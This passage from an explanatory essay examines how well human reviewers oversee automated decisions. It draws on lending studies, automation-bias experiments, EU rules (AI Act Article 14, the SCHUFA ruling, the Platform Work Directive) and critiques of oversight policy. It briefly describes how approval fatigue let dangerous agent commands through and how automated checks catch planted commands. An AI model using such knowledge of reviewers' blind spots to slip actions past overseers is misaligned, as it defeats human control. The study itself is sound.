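Berg compared the loans that the new rule affected with those it did not. Defaults within two years fell in both groups, but much further among the newly reviewed loans. The odds ratio was 0.414, which would cut a 5 per cent default rate to about 2.1 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule changed, and the extra fall came suddenly when it did, so the recovering economy is an unlikely explanation.

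Berg also compared default rates on either side of the new threshold, among loans worth 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value. Of the loans rated 5, which an officer could grant alone, 4.36 per cent defaulted. Loans rated 6 should have been riskier, but a risk manager had reviewed them, and only 2.54 per cent defaulted. There was no such drop between the two ratings under the old rule. In his main model, a review cut the odds of default by 66 per cent.

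Officers could have distorted this comparison by altering an entry to change a rating from 6 to 5. The bank had kept their first entries, so Berg repeated the test with the original ratings. The estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The loans that the risk managers rejected would probably have lost the bank money, which suggests that the managers did not reduce defaults simply by turning away good customers. Berg estimates that about 15 per cent of these loans would have defaulted within two years, although his stated assumptions give 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, or 5 per cent a year, the bank would lose roughly 1.5 per cent of the money lent each year, because it recovers about 69 per cent of each defaulted loan. That loss is larger than its margin of about 1 per cent.

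The study does not show which part of the arrangement made the reviews effective. The risk managers had different incentives, the supporting documents, a day or two to decide and the final say. Berg credits the opposing incentives, partly because a review helped as much with an experienced loan officer as with an inexperienced one. But that comparison does not separate the effect of the incentives from that of the documents.

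### Ratings written for the reviewer

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found a less encouraging result in 10,568 client ratings proposed by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks that lent to small businesses. Each rating combined the client's financial figures with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as the quality of the firm's management. The loan officer could override the calculated rating by giving written reasons. For 77 per cent of ratings, a credit officer then had to approve the result and could correct it.

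Loan officers knew in advance which ratings a credit officer would review, and they proposed higher ratings in those cases. The increase was about 0.2 of a notch on an eight-notch scale, equivalent to raising one client in five by a full notch. The credit officers seem to have expected this, because they lowered the ratings they reviewed by 0.12 of a notch on average. But a loan officer who added a notch could expect the review to remove only about an eighth of it.

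Credit officers mostly corrected overrides and made almost no changes to flattering answers to the seven questions. An override stands out in the file, whereas an "above average" rating for management looks like any other opinion. Experienced loan officers tended to raise the answers, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides. The loan officers who raised answers were also adjusting inputs, but to get past a human reviewer rather than a program.

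At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could also see which clients defaulted. Clients whom loan officers had upgraded defaulted less often than others with similar financial figures, so the upgrades reflected real information about the clients. The credit officers' corrections did not help predict default. However, there were only 161 defaults, and the banks had not assigned the reviews at random. Only one bank had a substantial mix of reviewed and unreviewed ratings, and the inflation at that bank was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for officers' experience and gender.

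The two studies are compatible because Berg measured defaults among the loans granted, and Brown and colleagues tested whether corrections improved the ratings. Some of the difference may also come from the information the reviewers had. A risk manager can compare a mortgage application with an appraisal, but a credit officer who has never met the owner of a bakery has little basis for challenging a loan officer's opinion of her.

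The furniture company could therefore hire a clerk to repair addresses and still have a weak check. If the clerk learns that the dispatcher questions unusual unloading times, he may start entering ordinary ones. The dispatcher would need to see both what the customer wrote and the clerk's version.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes two ways of using a second reviewer. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both judge the case without knowing the other's answer. If each catches 60 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 16 per cent. But two dispatchers who use the same outdated map will both miss a bridge closure it doesn't show, even if they never speak to each other.

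### Remedies for people who oversee AI

*TechDispatch* and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* both recommend ways to support the person who checks an AI system. The second is a position paper that does not test its proposals, but others have tested some of them, or similar ones.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's output. EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own answer first. With these methods, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion with an explanation. They liked the most effective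 designs least, so a company that lets its reviewers choose may lose the benefit. The task was to replace an ingredient in a meal, and a short experiment cannot show whether the effect would last through months of real work.

A reviewer's first judgment depends on the quality of her information. Developers often give her an explanation of the system's output, but the explanation comes from the same system and can make a wrong answer more convincing. In another experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The dispatcher would learn more from the drivers' reports than from an account of how the planner weighed each route. The mortgage study supports giving reviewers separate documents, though neither lending study varied only the reviewer's information.

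*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends asking people for fewer, more substantial approvals. An agent would finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together. In one hour, a reviewer can spend 12 seconds on each of 300 separate prompts or six minutes on each of ten batches. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, which supports this idea, but the experiment did not assign anyone to a version with fewer prompts. Somebody also has to decide what goes into the ten batches, and if they leave out actions by mistake, nobody reviews them.

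Random sampling can help find errors that such a selection misses. Suppose a benefits office makes thousands of decisions a month and reviewers carefully check 200 at random. An error that affects one decision in a hundred will appear in the sample about 87 per cent of the time, but one that affects one in a thousand will appear only about 18 per cent of the time. EDPS warns that reviewers usually examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect. Sampling can therefore improve the system, but a family that has already lost its benefit by mistake may still need someone to correct its case.

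Rotation has been tested well in lending. Officers who have managed a loan for years may hesitate to report that the borrower is in trouble, because it reflects badly on their earlier judgment. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini found in 2010 that officers reported bad news more accurately when they knew a colleague was about to take over. Berg cites this as evidence that rotation reduces the problem. The finding supports rotating people who might hide a mistake, but the proposals for AI agents also use rotation to prevent fatigue. Rotation would also have a drawback at the depot, since a new dispatcher would not know which lanes are too narrow.

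Regular practice without the system is meant to preserve the skill a reviewer needs, and aviation regulators already recommend it for pilots. The evidence for other overseers is mostly indirect, because the colonoscopy studies looked at whether skill fades, not at how much practice would preserve it. The dispatcher could plan the routes for three vans by hand each Friday and compare them with the planner's. The company would use a little more diesel if her routes were worse, but she would practise the right skill and might find something the planner's routes didn't account for. Showing people examples of failure during training has more direct support, since EDPS cites research in which it reduced automation bias.

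Automated checks can handle routine cases and send the rest to a person. Anthropic's classifier outperformed human testers on planted commands, which supports using automated checks for the routine cases. It is less certain that they will send the right cases to a person. EDPS warns against assuming that a system will detect an unusual case, because it may be unable to identify situations beyond its abilities. Software at the depot could easily flag a route that exceeds a driver's legal hours, but it could not flag the closed bridge until somebody entered the closure.

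None of these measures helps much if the reviewer's employer wants her to approve. The EDPS reports an experiment in which the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to limit bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff formally had to validate the automated debt notices. Many passed them on without a proper review because management set volume targets.

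### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately.

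These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change came into force on 27 July. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amended *Article 113* confirms the first date.

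A company might satisfy an inspector under Article 14 while employing only a translator, by showing that she had completed a course, that her screen had an override button and that her contract allowed her to use it. Johann Laux, who studies oversight law, describes this risk in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. A company could give an employee two sheets of paper warning her about bias and errors, then tick a box saying it had instructed her. It would have to test her to learn whether she could use the instructions. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives an inspector grounds to ask for such a test, but much will depend on the standards, which are unfinished.

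The Act also leaves out many translators. Planning software that only assigns parcels to vans is probably not high-risk, although software that assigns work based on drivers' behaviour could be. Poland's job-centre program might not count as AI, because its designers wrote the scoring rules themselves and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

### The SCHUFA ruling

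Under EU data protection law, the test is instead whether a machine made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In one case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

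The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If the court had counted only the lender's final step as a decision, the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

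This reasoning identifies a translator more reliably, because it depends on how the score is used rather than who signs the letter. A bank clerk who passes on every rejection would not make those rejections human decisions. Similarly, the EDPS recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and provide oversight accordingly.

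However, the court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and a high rate of agreement cannot show whether it is strong enough. The law also permits some automated decisions, such as those the person has explicitly consented to, provided that she can ask for human intervention. But the person who intervenes could be another translator, who retypes the same figures and reads out the same score.

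### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive covers people whose work an app assigns, such as couriers and taxi drivers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists their rights to get information about the automated systems, have a person review significant decisions, and contest those decisions. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

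The directive also addresses two problems that the Polish counsellors and Amazon's vendor managers faced. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems the authority to override decisions, and must not dismiss or punish them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. Couriers know which roads were closed and which customers lied about a missing meal, so they can give a reviewer information that did not come from the app.

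A manager could still approve each suspension after only glancing at the app's recommendation. But a courier who asks for a review is entitled to a written reply within two weeks, which makes it harder to approve suspensions without learning anything about them. The directive would not help the depot's dispatcher, because the furniture company is not a labour platform.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. On 3 December, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four had missed the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

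### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they expect reviewers to do things that research suggests people mostly cannot do, such as reliably spotting a system's mistakes. A government can then answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the human who reviews it, so the system stays in use and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails.

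Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewers. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it before the agency could go ahead.

Good evidence supports his concern, including Michigan's false fraud findings. Laux says people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the human cannot oversee the system. The EDPS agrees that organisations use oversight to excuse poor systems and may put off proper testing because they expect staff to catch the errors.

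Laux accepts that overseers are fallible. His proposal for "institutionalised distrust", as EDPS summarises it, is to design the rules to account for human error and bias. Organisations would have to justify each system, limit overseers' terms, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests on the oversight itself. People could also challenge decisions in court. Much of this is compatible with Green's plan, but Laux focuses more on improving human oversight after a system is in use.

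A second reply is that critics expect too much of one person. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as one safety measure among several and divide it into layers. A radiologist might correct today's report, a developer might look for patterns across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. One layer can fail without making the whole arrangement useless, but only if the people in each layer have different information. If the developer sees only the cases that the radiologist marked as wrong, both will miss the same errors.

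The mortgage study also counts against the more general claim that people cannot improve on a system's decisions. The risk managers stopped many bad loans that the program and the loan officers would have let through. They had documents to compare, a reason to object and the power to refuse. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because the Swiss credit officers also had formal power to correct ratings, but their corrections did not predict default.

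Such evidence does not have to be expensive to collect. Before Poland introduced its program, the ministry could have given fifty counsellors written cases with known errors in the profiles, allowing about five minutes per case. It would soon have learned how many errors the counsellors caught, and whether they corrected the profile or went back and changed an answer.
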